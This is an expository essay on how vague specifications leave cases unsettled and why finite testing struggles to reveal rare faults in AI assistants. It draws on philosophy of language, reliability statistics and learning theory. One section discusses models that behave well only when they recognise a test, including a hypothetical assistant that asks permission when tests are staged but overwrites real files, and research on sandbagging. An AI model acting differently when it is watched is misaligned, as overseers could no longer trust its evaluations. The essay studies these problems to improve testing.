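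*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (Ben-Yami, 2025) criticises Waismann for failing to distinguish semantic points, about what words apply to, from epistemic points, about what we can know. The cat passage is open to this charge, because Waismann first asks about evidence, whether patting the cat and hearing it purr could make him absolutely certain that his statement was true, and then about the word, what he should say if the cat became enormous. Ben-Yami concludes that we should follow Wittgenstein's handling of the idea instead. Shapiro and Roberts's formulation seems to escape this particular criticism, since it mentions use and facts but nobody's knowledge.

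Some philosophers, called epistemicists, believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. If they are right, there was a fact about whether a two-week recovery counts as irreversible even before the developers set their limit. But the developers could not have discovered it, so they would still have had to choose a limit.

### Hart's park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed Waismann's term for a different purpose. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), discusses a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The legislators chose peace and quiet over motor traffic, but they never weighed peace and quiet against children's pleasure. Hart concludes that their aim is indeterminate on this point and that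 someone must now make a choice. This happens, he argues, because legislators can't foresee every combination of circumstances and because their aims stay partly unformed until a case forces them to weigh one thing against another.

Hart argues that teaching by example and stating a general rule both leave some cases unsettled. If a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same, it is unclear whether the boy must use his left hand, do it slowly, or put the hat under the seat. The rule "Every man must take off his hat" seems clearer, but it can still be doubtful whether a general word applies to a new case. All anyone can do then is compare the new case with the plain ones and ask whether it is similar enough in relevant respects. Rules of interpretation reduce this doubt but do not end it, because they also contain general words.

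Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, shows how far Hart's example is from Waismann's concern. Waismann was thinking of experiences he could not yet imagine, whereas Hart's legislators could easily have imagined roller skates. Bix also argues that Hart's case for leaving judges some discretion rests on policy, not on a theory of language. Hart accepted that officials could freeze the meaning of "vehicle" by listing a few features and ignoring everything else, but objected that they would then be deciding future cases blindly.

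Developers can do the same, sometimes with little downside. Hart thought that a fairly rigid rule works well against killing because so few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life. He thought a standard such as "take reasonable care", by contrast, has to leave room for judgement. A rule that the assistant must ask before overwriting an only copy is more like the rule against killing, because asking causes very little trouble and few circumstances would make the developers prefer that the assistant not ask.

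Hart, though, is too quick to conclude that an aim is indeterminate because nobody considered the case. Bix notes that Hart could have asked what the legislators would have said about skateboards if they had thought of them. We can settle the file assistant's overwrite the same way, by asking what the developers would have said, although nobody foresaw it. If the developers' answer about another case would depend on which example they saw first, or on who was asking, the question has no single answer and that case may really be unsettled.

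Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, challenged Hart's account of plain cases. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example of a working truck that serves as a war memorial. Everybody would call it a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it, and Fuller argued that we have to consult the rule's purpose to decide. Similarly, suppose the assistant permanently overwrites the previous day's temporary log on a company's server every night, as everyone wants. The action is irreversible, but the developers don't want the assistant to ask each time. Since the specification is what the developers intend, it settles this case too, and the written rule "ask before anything irreversible" is a faulty proxy for it.

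### Meaning potential in linguistics

The previous section treated meaning as potential because it concerns possible cases as well as actual ones. Some linguists and psychologists use the phrase *meaning potential* differently, for the range of contributions a word can make, from which a context selects. The Norwegian psychologist Ragnar Rommetveit developed the idea in the 1970s. The linguist Michael Halliday applied it more broadly, to everything a language enables its speakers to mean. Jens Allwood, a Swedish linguist, has defined a word's meaning potential as, roughly, all the information people remember using the word to convey, with each new context activating part of it.

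Norén and Linell, in *Meaning potentials and the interaction between lexis and contexts*, tested the idea on the Swedish adjective *ny* ("new"), using recorded language rather than invented sentences. They reject both the view that a word has one abstract meaning that speakers fill in as needed and the view that it has a simple list of uses. Their evidence comes from the construction *x-och-x* (literally "x and x"), which Swedish speakers use mostly in conversation to mean roughly "x, well, it depends what you mean by x".

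Suppose someone says that the company's server is *ny* ("new"), and a colleague answers "*ny och ny*". The server might be straight from the factory, second-hand but new to the company, or just a replacement for the one that broke. The colleague may agree about all the facts and still doubt that "new" is the right word. As they talk, they settle what "new" will mean on this occasion. Norén and Linell regard such exchanges as the speakers' own analysis of the word, based on what they know it *can* mean. The study covers one adjective and one construction, so it is better evidence that speakers negotiate meanings than that all words work this way.

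The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) describes a similar proposal by the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who holds that word meanings are radically underdetermined, so people can renegotiate them from one conversation to the next. Linell adds that we can hardly specify beforehand which contexts will be relevant. This matters for anyone writing instructions.

Some defenders of stable word senses reply that *ny* has several fixed senses, as a dictionary would list them, and that people say "*ny och ny*" to ask which one the speaker intended. Others, the semantic minimalists, hold that apart from a small class of words such as "I" and "now", a word contributes the same thing in every context. They attribute the variation to how people use words, since a speaker can use a sentence to convey much more than it literally means. They also point out how easily we report what others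 say. If Anna says that the server is new, Ben can tell somebody else that Anna said the server is new, without first reconstructing her conversation.

A tester doesn't need to settle this dispute. On either view, an annotator who has only the sentence "ask before anything irreversible" may be missing something the developers knew from their situation, such as which backups the server keeps. The annotator should then ask them, because here, unlike in the case of the reconstructed contract, an answer exists but the sentence leaves it out.

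### How far people agree

In 1978 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether things belonged to particular categories, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and asked them again in a later session. People agreed about the clear members and non-members, but on the cases in between they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers.

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) found variation even in the concepts behind common nouns. Louis Marti, Shengyi Wu, Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd asked participants to judge how similar animals were to one another and which features they had, and to do the same for American politicians. The researchers then grouped people by their answers, using a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance, and used a technique from ecology to estimate how many variants their sample had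 missed. They concluded that common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. Participants were mostly unaware of this variation and overestimated how many other people shared their own concept.

These numbers may overstate how much people differ in applying a word, since two people can disagree about how similar a penguin is to a whale and still apply "penguin" to exactly the same animals. The variation would matter more when people have to classify something new by its similarity to familiar cases, which is the situation Hart described. The participants' overconfidence may be the more practical worry, because a developer who assumes that everyone understands "irreversible" the same way has no reason to define it.

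### Stress tests of written specifications

AI companies now publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, and these documents have gaps and conflicts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Anthropic and collaborators, reports a systematic search for them. The researchers started from a list of more than 3,000 values and generated over 300,000 requests in which a model could not fully satisfy two legitimate values at once. They gave the requests to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each response favoured each value. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests.

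If a document settles a case, models trained to follow it should respond alike. Models from different companies follow different documents, so their disagreement could have other causes. Comparing OpenAI's models is more informative because they share a published specification. Cases where all of these models broke the specification were 5 to 13 times as common among requests that produced high disagreement as among other requests. When the researchers read such cases, they found contradictory principles and ambiguous passages. The language models they used to judge compliance also disagreed, partly because they interpreted the same wording differently.

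The 70,000 cases can't be used to estimate how often users run into such conflicts, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. Agreement among models also doesn't show that a specification is clear, since the models may have learned the same habit from similar training data. Still, checking for disagreement takes little effort and seems to work as a way to find passages for people to reread. Developers can use related techniques to search for a model's errors, but that requires somebody to know the right answers.

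### Young's impossibility argument

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that the gaps can never close, because no specification can completely capture what counts as harm. Let O be the correct classification of every state of the world as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about the correct classification before we consult the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that if O is external to the specification, then

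I(O; I) < H(O)

In the proof sketch, O contains information that I lacks because O is external. If I captured O perfectly, I(O; I) would equal H(O), and I would fully determine O. This contradicts the first step, so I(O; I) must be strictly less than H(O).

The problem is in the proof's first step. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the result, the coin is external to the note, but the note fully records how it landed. H(O) and I(O; I) are both one bit. In general, I(O; I) is at most H(O), with equality exactly when I determines O. To get a strict inequality, Young has to assume that the specification leaves something about harm undetermined, which is what the proof is supposed to show. Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge.

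Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, where higher is better. But a specification that labelled every harmful state harmless and every harmless state harmful would score the maximum of 1, because reversing its labels gives the correct ones. The ratio is also an average, so rare cases barely affect it. Suppose the concept to specify is "irreversible", and one action in 100 is a permanent deletion, one in 50,000 overwrites the only copy of some data, and the rest are reversible. A specification that lists only deletions misses every overwrite but still scores about 0.996.

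The theorem is also hard to apply to unsettled cases. Young defines O as a function that classifies every state, so the theorem concerns correct answers that a specification fails to include. But Young's main example is a medical system that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, and "harm" seems to have no single reading there. If nothing settles which choice does less harm, O has no value in that case, so the specification has not left out a correct answer.

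Young may still be right that nobody will ever write down everything that counts as harm, but Hart's two handicaps are a better reason to think so than the theorem. The handicaps are more severe in some cases than in others. A company could, for example, completely specify the permitted behaviour of a machine with twelve buttons. Young's practical advice, to build systems that recognise when they are uncertain and then act cautiously, is sensible even without the theorem.

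### Errors and decisions

When a case is doubtful, a tester can ask whether informed judges agree about it after reflection. The judges first learn the available facts, such as whether another copy exists, what recovery would take and why the developers wanted the rule. Each judge then says privately what the developers' intention requires. They read one another's reasons and answer again in private, so that nobody just follows the most senior judge. If nearly all of them agree on an answer, the tester can treat the case as settled and score it. If they stay divided, or agree that the developers' intention doesn't settle the case, the tester leaves it out of the error count and reports it separately. The test at the start of this section would then have three errors in 990 settled cases, and ten cases awaiting a decision.

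Without this procedure, a split vote is hard to interpret. When Pochampally's annotators divided two to one, the dissenter might have overlooked a detail in some scenarios and found a real gap in others. Convergence is evidence that the developers' intention settles the case, but it doesn't make the answer correct, since a whole community can mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night. The tester should also decide what "nearly all" means before seeing what the assistant did.

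Whoever has authority over the specification decides the cases it does not settle. Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the way judges extend precedents with the way AI systems extend their training data, and notes that a judge's published reasons guide whoever decides the next case. Developers can likewise record their decisions and reasons. Once they decide a case x, c(x) has a value, and an assistant that departs from it makes an error.

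The developers' decision should not make the assistant's earlier action an error. Hart observed that people who must take "reasonable care" sometimes learn only from a court, after the event, that they failed to. If a tester judges the assistant this way, the developers may spend weeks looking for a fault in its training when the actual problem was that they had never decided what it should do. Until they decide, they can tell the assistant to ask whenever such a case comes up, since a needless question does far less harm than a lost file.

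## How often ordinary tests meet a rare case

A tester who doesn't suspect the file assistant's fault has to wait for an overwrite of a file's only copy to come up by chance, which happens once in 50,000 actions.

### The chance of a miss

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn test action lands in the divergence set. Here p is 1/50,000. A single test misses the set with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent these probabilities multiply, so the chance that n tests all miss it is

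(1 − p)^n

When p is small, this is very close to e^(−np), where np is the average number of rare cases in a test of that size. A test of 1,000 actions misses the overwrite 98% of the time, and a test of 10,000 misses it 82% of the time. Even a test of 50,000 actions, which contains one such overwrite on average, misses it 37% of the time.

If n tests turn up no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, the error rate at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of finding no errors. The solution is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of meeting a fault that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

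For the file assistant, 10,000 clean tests give a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is fifteen times the true error rate. To get the bound down to 1 in 50,000, the tester needs about 150,000 clean tests. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in 95% or more of test series of the same length. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound, because that also depends on what we knew about the system beforehand.

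A software company can run 150,000 tests if it can afford to mark them, but a popular assistant is soon used far more often than that. Ten million uses lead to about 200 overwritten files, which cost $4 million at $20,000 each. The same assistant gets a perfect score on a 10,000-action test four times out of five.

These figures assume independent tests. Suppose the tester draws 100 work sessions of 100 actions each. If each affected session contains one overwrite, the chance of missing them all is still 82%. If each affected session contains ten, and one session in 5,000 is affected, overwrites are just as common overall, but the chance of missing them all rises to 98%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence between tests by treating the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown.

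### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Butler and Finelli made this argument about safety-critical software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used the same formula, in which 1 − (1 − p)^n is the chance that a program fails at least once in n inputs. They considered flight-control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If it processes ten inputs a second, the chance of failure on each input can be no more than about 3 in 10^15. At that rate, one copy would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce a first failure.

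Butler and Finelli examined whether testers could finish sooner by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of bug removal. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

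Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month in service, and testers can run an input every tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement takes about 16 days. They set this case aside because real-time control systems don't work like that. An AI assistant is closer to the exception, since testers can run many copies at once and much faster than any user works. For the file assistant, marking the results is therefore a bigger obstacle than the time it takes to run the tests.

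Also in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free record tells someone who knows nothing else about a program. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, they calculated, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. If we count actions instead of hours, the chance that the file assistant follows 10,000 clean actions with ten million more is about 0.1%. These figures depend on one way of representing complete ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that other reasonable choices can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An assessor can be confident of very high reliability after a feasible amount of testing only if they were fairly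 confident of it beforehand.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, even though the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

The best-known modern version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse than the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three with miles in place of tests. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, on which about 96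 people would die. Injuries are 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than human drivers on that measure.

A company with 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in less than seven weeks, but doing so would expose the public to the risk it was trying to measure. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini says the RAND conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor how people use it changes.

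### How much other evidence must supply

People usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics represents that knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results. But an assessor has to supply the whole distribution, and when the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion may depend heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify.

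With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor has to specify much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) present in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a goal g for the failure rate, a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than g, and the lowest failure rate any real system could have. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these three values. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so the assessor can't be too optimistic by accident.

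Suppose n tests have produced no failures, and we want to claim that the failure rate is at most p, where p is larger than g. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ on a rate of exactly g and the rest on a rate just above p. A system just above p breaks the claim while having the best chance of getting through the test unnoticed. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − g)^n / [ θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n ]

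Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND problem, with the goal that the cars be a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who started 90% confident that the cars met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that they were as safe as human drivers. An assessor who started 10% confident would need 476 million.

The same formula applies to the file assistant. Suppose the goal is 1 error in 5 million actions and the claim is 1 in 50,000. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the assistant meets the goal needs about 38,000 clean tests, and one who starts out 10% confident needs about 260,000. For 10,000 clean tests to be enough, the assessor must start out 94% confident. Those tests raise the assessor's confidence by only one percentage point, so the rest has to come from other evidence.

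No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that the true rate is below g, because the assessor's statements are consistent with a rate of exactly g. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simulations, the record of similar systems, or a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify by conventional means. For the file assistant, that mechanism might be a short program that checks for a second copy before allowing any overwrite.

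Evidence also counts for less when conditions change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and its maker wants to make the same claim in another. If the maker is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the assessor is 90% sure that summer driving is no riskier than winter driving, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. This reasoning would not help if the file assistant were moved to merging archives, because nobody could claim that merging carries no more risk of overwriting.

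A system can also look safer than the evidence warrants when its error log doesn't record what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a safety monitor that can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. They found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from a log that doesn't distinguish these errors, even when they try to use it cautiously.

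The other habit is to restart the count after fixing a fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. One reason for caution is that a fix can introduce a new fault, and only another long run of clean operation would show that it hadn't.

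### Cases that are rare in tests and common in use

So far the tests have come from the same work that the assistant goes on to do. Srivastava's lower bounds concern what happens when they don't. Let

- p be the probability of the divergence set in the tests, as before,
- q be its probability in actual use, which may be much larger,
- n be the number of tests,
- ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ be the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, on inputs inside and outside the set,
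- L be the difference between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, and
- R be the average loss in use, which is qℓ₁ + (1 − q)ℓ₀.

(Srivastava writes ε for p, δ for q and m for n.) The tester sees only outputs and wants to estimate R. A *passive* tester draws inputs at random from the test distribution. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation there is a model, either a safe one or an unsafe one, on which the passive tester's average error is at least

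(qL/4)(1 − p)^n

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically outside the divergence set. With probability (1 − p)^n, none of the tests fall in that set, so the tester has the same record for both models. But their losses in use differ by qL, so no estimate can be close to both. If the estimate lies between the two values, its errors on the two models add up to qL and average qL/2. Srivastava's version of the argument loses another factor of two, which gives the 4.

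Suppose the assistant now merges archives, and one action in ten overwrites the only copy of some data, but the test cases still come from the old server. Then q = 0.1 and p = 1/50,000. Each error counts as a loss of 1, so L = 1. With 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.025 × 0.82, or about 0.02. The two models' true error rates in the new job are 0% and 10%, and the tester's estimate must be off by at least two percentage points on average for one of them. The estimate could be too low or too high, since a tester who assumes the worst will overestimate the safe model's error rate.

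The result assumes that the tests are independent, that the tester has no sample of actual use, and that nothing known in advance rules out the unsafe model. The second assumption is often the easiest to change. If the tester draws 100 actions from the archive job, the chance of missing every overwrite is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000.

An *adaptive* tester chooses each input in the light of the previous answers. For this tester Srivastava proves a lower bound of

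(pL/4)(1 − np)

The proof uses a family of models whose divergence sets are distributed at random over the possible inputs. Every new input has the same probability p of being in the set, whatever the tester has learned so far, so no strategy can find an input in the set with probability greater than np in n tests. For the file assistant's numbers, that limit is 20%, compared with an 18% chance for random draws.

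In the example, the adaptive bound is only 0.000004, about 5,000 times smaller than the passive one. It depends on p, not q, because a set scattered in this way is, on average, as rare in use as in the tests. A tester who always reported an error rate of zero would be off by only 1 in 50,000 on average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester must overlook a fault that is rare in tests and common in use. Srivastava proves that stronger conclusion only in a separate result, which relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions and assumes that the inputs met in use depend on a secret key the tester lacks. The paper also covers testers who can look inside the model.

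### When a system responds to the test itself

A tester who thinks of the overwrite can simply set one up and see what the assistant does. This works only if the assistant behaves the same way in real use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies systems whose behaviour depends on a clue about whether they are being tested. The clue could be the wording of the instructions, the format of the task or the kind of files on the server.

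Write h(x, z) for what a system does with input x when the available clue is z. Stripped down, the theorem concerns two possible learned concepts such that

h₁(x, test) = h₂(x, test) for every x in the test, but h₁(x*, use) ≠ h₂(x*, use) for some x*

Santos-Grueiro's full version covers whole exchanges and systems that act partly at random. It has three assumptions: the tester observes a finite set of exchanges, the possible concepts include some that respond to the clue, and two of the possible concepts agree throughout the test but differ elsewhere. Those two concepts then give every possible test record the same probability, so no way of scoring the records can tell them apart.

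The third assumption matters most, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a proof that evaluation is useless. Without the clue, the argument would be the same one that separated "ask before deleting" from "ask before anything irreversible". The clue makes the argument hold even when x* is in the test. For example, the assistant could ask permission every time a tester stages an overwrite and still overwrite files in the company's real folders without asking.

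This can happen without anything like an intention to deceive. Santos-Grueiro simulated agents crossing a grid with lava on it. In the test layouts, guardrails always marked the safe path. One agent avoided the lava whether or not there were guardrails, while another took a risky shortcut whenever guardrails were scarce. Over 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in the test and the second failed 0.008% of the time. When the guardrails appeared only half the time, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48%. An agent that merely relied on the guardrails to find its way would also pass the test and fail without them, so passing doesn't distinguish that reliance from a deliberate change in behavior. Including layouts without guardrails is a simple remedy, once somebody thinks of it.

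Recognition also changes the arithmetic of random testing. Suppose the assistant recognises a fraction r of tests, whatever their content, and behaves perfectly in those. The chance that n tests reveal nothing is then

(1 − p(1 − r))^n

If r is 0.9, a test of 10,000 actions has a 98% chance of missing the fault, and the tester needs 1.5 million actions for a 95% chance of finding it. If r is 1, the test can't find the fault, however many actions it includes.

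The theorem does not establish how large r is for real models, which is an empirical question. Santos-Grueiro cites earlier work on *sandbagging*, in which language models deliberately underperform on assessments. Pochampally found that ten models checked with the user less often when acting than when judging a described action. This is weaker evidence, because a model can respond to a change of format without recognising a test.

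Making tests resemble real use should reduce the problem, and Santos-Grueiro gives a bound on how much. Let I be the information, in natural units, that the system's observations carry about whether it is in a test or in use, when the two are equally likely. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If I is 0.005, no kind of action can be more than ten percentage points more likely in one setting than in the other, which rules out a wholesale change of behaviour. But the fault in the file assistant affects only one action in 50,000, and the value of I would have to be at most 2 in 10 billion to limit V to that level. Behaviour in rare cases can therefore differ between the two settings even when the tests are realistic.

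The most realistic data come from actual use. Salako and Muhammad describe a large American field trial of safety warnings in cars. The researchers recorded video and took data from the vehicles ten times a second, then used the recordings to classify alerts as valid, false or missed. A company could record its assistant's real work and mark it afterwards. The assistant would have no special test to recognise, so p would equal q. But the rare case would be just as rare, and the first recorded overwrite would already have destroyed somebody's file. Replaying old tasks on a copy of the server avoids the damage, but the copy may contain clues that the task is a test.

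### Whether real faults resemble the worst case

Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds rest on constructed worst cases, and that typical trained models may not behave like them. Real faults often have a pattern. A tester who catches the file assistant overwriting the only copy of a file can easily guess the rest of its divergence set. If the set were chosen at random, a failure on one file would not help the tester predict failures on others.

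Some evidence from conventional software supports this objection. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are intrinsically harder than others. If failures are concentrated on hard inputs, testers can look for them there.

The same paper also reports less encouraging data from some large software systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A system with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years, and fixing any one fault would barely change that rate. Littlewood and Strigini also note that software tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a bridge fails under too much of some identifiable stress. Neither observation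 comes from trained neural networks, whose faults may have a different pattern.

The objection is a good reason not to apply the adaptive bound to the file assistant. But it doesn't change the chance that a random test misses the divergence set, (1 − p)^n, which depends only on the set's probability p and the number of draws n. Ten thousand independent draws are as likely to miss a compact, easily described set of overwrites as a scattered set of the same probability, so the pattern helps only if the tester uses it to choose which cases to try.

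## When a finite test is enough

If a tester can rule out most kinds of error in advance, a few tests may show what a system does on every input, including very rare ones. The clearest examples come from mathematics.

### Polynomials and quus

Suppose a program computes some polynomial of degree at most d, such as 3x² + 2x + 1, which has degree 2. Its values at any d + 1 points determine its values everywhere. If two such polynomials f and g agree at d + 1 points, their difference f − g is zero at all of those points and also has degree at most d. A polynomial of degree at most d has no more than d zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so f and g must be the same.

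A tester who knows that a program computes a polynomial of degree at most 1 can confirm that it computes x + 1 by trying two numbers. The quus version, x quus 1, equals x + 1 when x is below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. A polynomial that equals 5 at infinitely many points equals 5 everywhere, so x quus 1 is not a polynomial, and the tester's assumption already excludes it.

The limit on the degree is essential. Consider

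x + 1 − (53/57!) · x(x − 1)(x − 2) … (x − 56)

where 57! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 57. This polynomial equals x + 1 at every whole number from 0 to 56, and at 57 it equals 5. A tester who allows for degrees up to 57 needs 58 points, and one who allows for any degree never has enough.

### Machines with a known number of states

Edward Moore proved similar results in 1956 for finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of internal states and respond to each input by giving an output and moving to a next state. He showed that no finite experiment can single out one machine among all possible machines, because some other machine would have given the same outputs. But if the tester knows how many states the machine has, and the machine can reach every state from every other, a finite experiment can identify its behaviour.

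In 1978 Tsun Chow turned this idea into a method for testing software against a design. Suppose the design has n states and the tester is sure that the program has at most m. The tester makes the program go through every transition in the design, follows each one with every sequence of up to m − n further inputs, and then applies inputs that tell the design's states apart. If all the outputs match, the program follows the design on input sequences of any length.

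The number of tests needed depends on how many extra states the tester allows for. A machine with twelve buttons might behave normally until somebody presses six particular buttons in order. This hidden behavior needs only about six extra states, but to rule it out the tester has to try all 12⁶ (about three million) sequences of six buttons. A language model is much harder to test this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, the number of possible texts that are 1,000 pieces long has about 4,700 digits, and nobody knows a useful limit on how many of them a model treats differently.

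### How many examples single out a concept

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, give a general measure of how many examples it takes to identify a concept. Let C be a class of concepts that we consider possible. A *teaching sequence* for a concept c is a list of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in C. The *teaching dimension* of C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept in C needs the most examples:

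TD(C) = the maximum, over all c in C, of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c

A tester can use a teaching sequence as a test. If an assistant's learned concept belongs to C and the assistant correctly answers every example in a teaching sequence for the specification, it has learned the specification.

Some large classes have a small teaching dimension. Suppose we describe each action by 20 yes-or-no features and know that the assistant asks exactly when certain features are present and certain others absent. There are about 3.5 billion such rules, since a rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature. For rules of this kind over n features, r of which matter to the rule, *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension as the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1.

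Suppose one feature is whether the action is irreversible and another is whether it deletes something. The specification depends only on the first, so r is 1 and three examples are enough. Two are irreversible actions that differ in every other feature, so one is a deletion and the other is not. The third is a reversible action. The file assistant from the earlier sections, which asks only before deletions, fails on the irreversible action that isn't a deletion. The tester doesn't need to suspect overwriting, because the structure of the class determines which examples to try. But someone still has to include irreversibility in the list of features and find an action with the required combination.

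The result changes if the learned concept may differ from the specification on any single input. Let C contain the specification and, for each possible input, a concept that gets that input wrong and every other input right. Each test rules out only one rival, so a tester must try every input to confirm the specification. Goldman and Kearns use a class with this structure to show that exact identification can be much harder than approximate learning. The class is about as easy as a class can be by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure of how many random examples a learner needs to be approximately right.

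They also prove that removing one concept from such a class reduces its teaching dimension to 1. In our version, that concept is the specification. If we know that the assistant has exactly one fault, a single example, the input it gets wrong, identifies its learned concept. We need the long test only to establish that there is no fault.

### Getting right answers from a faulty program

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to get correct answers without having to rule out exceptions. For certain functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to compute the right answer on any input, even one where the program itself is always wrong. Warmbrand (2003) explains the method in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

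The simplest case is a linear function, which satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). For any r, it follows that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose a program is meant to multiply a whole number from 0 to 99,999 by 7 and keep only the last five digits. It errs on two of the 100,000 possible inputs, one of which is 12,345. To find the right answer for 12,345, we choose a random number, say 60,000, add it to 12,345, and run the program on the sum, 72,345, and on 60,000. It returns 06,415 and 20,000. Subtracting the second from the first, and adding 100,000 because the result is negative, gives 86,415, which is 7 × 12,345.

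This works because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 100,000 inputs (when x + r is too large, we again keep only the last five digits). If P is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, each of the two runs is wrong with probability ε, so both are right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. In the example, ε is 1/50,000, so the method gives the right answer at least 99.996% of the time. If we repeat it with three independent choices of r and take the majority answer, the chance of error is below one in 200 million.

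The probability is over the choice of r, so the guarantee holds for every x. A tester who has shown by ordinary random testing that P is right on at least 99% of inputs can therefore get a reliable answer on any input, however rare, without finding out where P fails.

The tester can check a program without an answer key by drawing two random inputs and checking whether P(x₁ + x₂) = P(x₁) + P(x₂). A program that always returns zero would pass, so the tester also checks whether adding 1 to the input adds 7 to the output. For multiplication with remainders, Warmbrand gives a version that uses about 5,000 rounds of the first check to have a 95% chance of rejecting any program that errs on at least a sixteenth of its inputs. The number of rounds does not grow with the size of the numbers.

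The additive check matters because it constrains the corrected answer on every input. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves a version of this result for programs that take a string of bits and return one bit. If the program fails the check with a small probability ε, then for every input x, at least about 1 − 4ε of the choices of r give the same corrected answer. The check alone does not show that this answer comes from the intended function, since a program that always returns zero also passes.

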